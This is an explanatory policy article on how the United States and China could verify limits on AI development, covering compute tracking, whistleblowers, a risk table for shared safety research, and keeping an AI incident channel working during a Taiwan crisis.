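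Training over the internet is a more serious problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. Those models are small by 2026 standards, but if the technique keeps improving, within a decade inspectors could be unable to detect frontier training runs.

Research on new algorithms is the hardest to police. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But developers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and those would be easier to detect.

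Like the Soviet germ programme, secret AI research would be easiest to expose through the people doing it. Scher, who works at an institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. He suggests paying them, as the American financial regulator does, and offering their families asylum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also predicts that whistleblowers will remain useful if training spreads across many small sites. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, leaving fewer people who could report it. These systems are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though Scher points out that people would object less to watching them constantly.

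Much of the equipment could be ready soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring at data centre gates, modelled on the missile treaties, would take less than two years to set up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could begin within about a year on where chips are, who owns them and how they are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't check.

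Avellar and Grunewald designed their checks to enforce American export controls, though they think the same tools could help monitor an international agreement. This is unlikely to reassure Beijing. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, after American lawmakers proposed putting location trackers in exported chips. China would probably accept such devices only if its own engineers had helped design them.

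### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues consider joint research on verification one of the safer kinds of cooperation. They judge each area of work by four risks: that it could advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
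|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Testing of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. One example would be a common definition of an AI incident. No such definition has been made public for the new incident channel. Countries may still try to write standards that favour their own companies.

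Verification methods are meant to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into it, without improving the system. But an engineer could hide a backdoor in a jointly built meter and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see.

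Testing is riskier because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can also make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Tests for hacking or weapons skills can also reveal what a government's own experts know. Knight and Singer's proposal to exchange methods without results would reduce some of this risk. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is riskier still because a partner could misuse or tamper with it.

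The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols were rated safest partly because they require so little of the participants. Verification research could do more good, because it could make a binding limit possible later, as the 1988 test-site experiment did. China and the United States could start it without first agreeing on what to limit.

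### Surviving a Taiwan crisis

The two governments would most need an AI agreement during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when Beijing has been most likely to stop talking. An agreement that relied on regular meetings would probably lapse within weeks of the crisis starting.

Russia and the United States have an agreement that doesn't rely on meetings. Since 1988, each has notified the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile, through communication centres staffed around the clock. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. Russia lost nothing by sending them, and an unannounced launch could have convinced the Americans they were under attack. The AI incident channel could work in much the same way if staff at both ends had standing permission to answer and both governments agreed in advance that answering would not count as a concession.

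An agreement to limit AI development would need more protection. Inspectors might have to leave, so sealed meters and cameras would have to keep sending data without them. If one government switched its meters off, the other would know within hours. That warning would help only if it came well before the cheater could gain much, and faster AI research would leave less time to respond.

Chip tracking is vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, which would stop the flow of new chips and make any hidden stock far more valuable. The two governments would therefore need to count existing chips before a crisis began. Each might hesitate to disclose the locations of its data centres, since the other could use them to choose targets, but satellite images already show the largest ones.

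The agreement would also have to let both armed forces prepare for war. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, doubts that either country will give up dangerous uses of AI that have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown flaws in software. A ban on those uses would probably be the first part of the agreement to fail. A rule against training models that nobody knows how to control would be more likely to last, provided that neither side believed such a model would win the war.

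Trump's decision on the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan could be an early test of the AI incident channel. If he approves the package and Beijing keeps answering, China will have treated the channel differently from the talks it broke off in 2022 and 2024.
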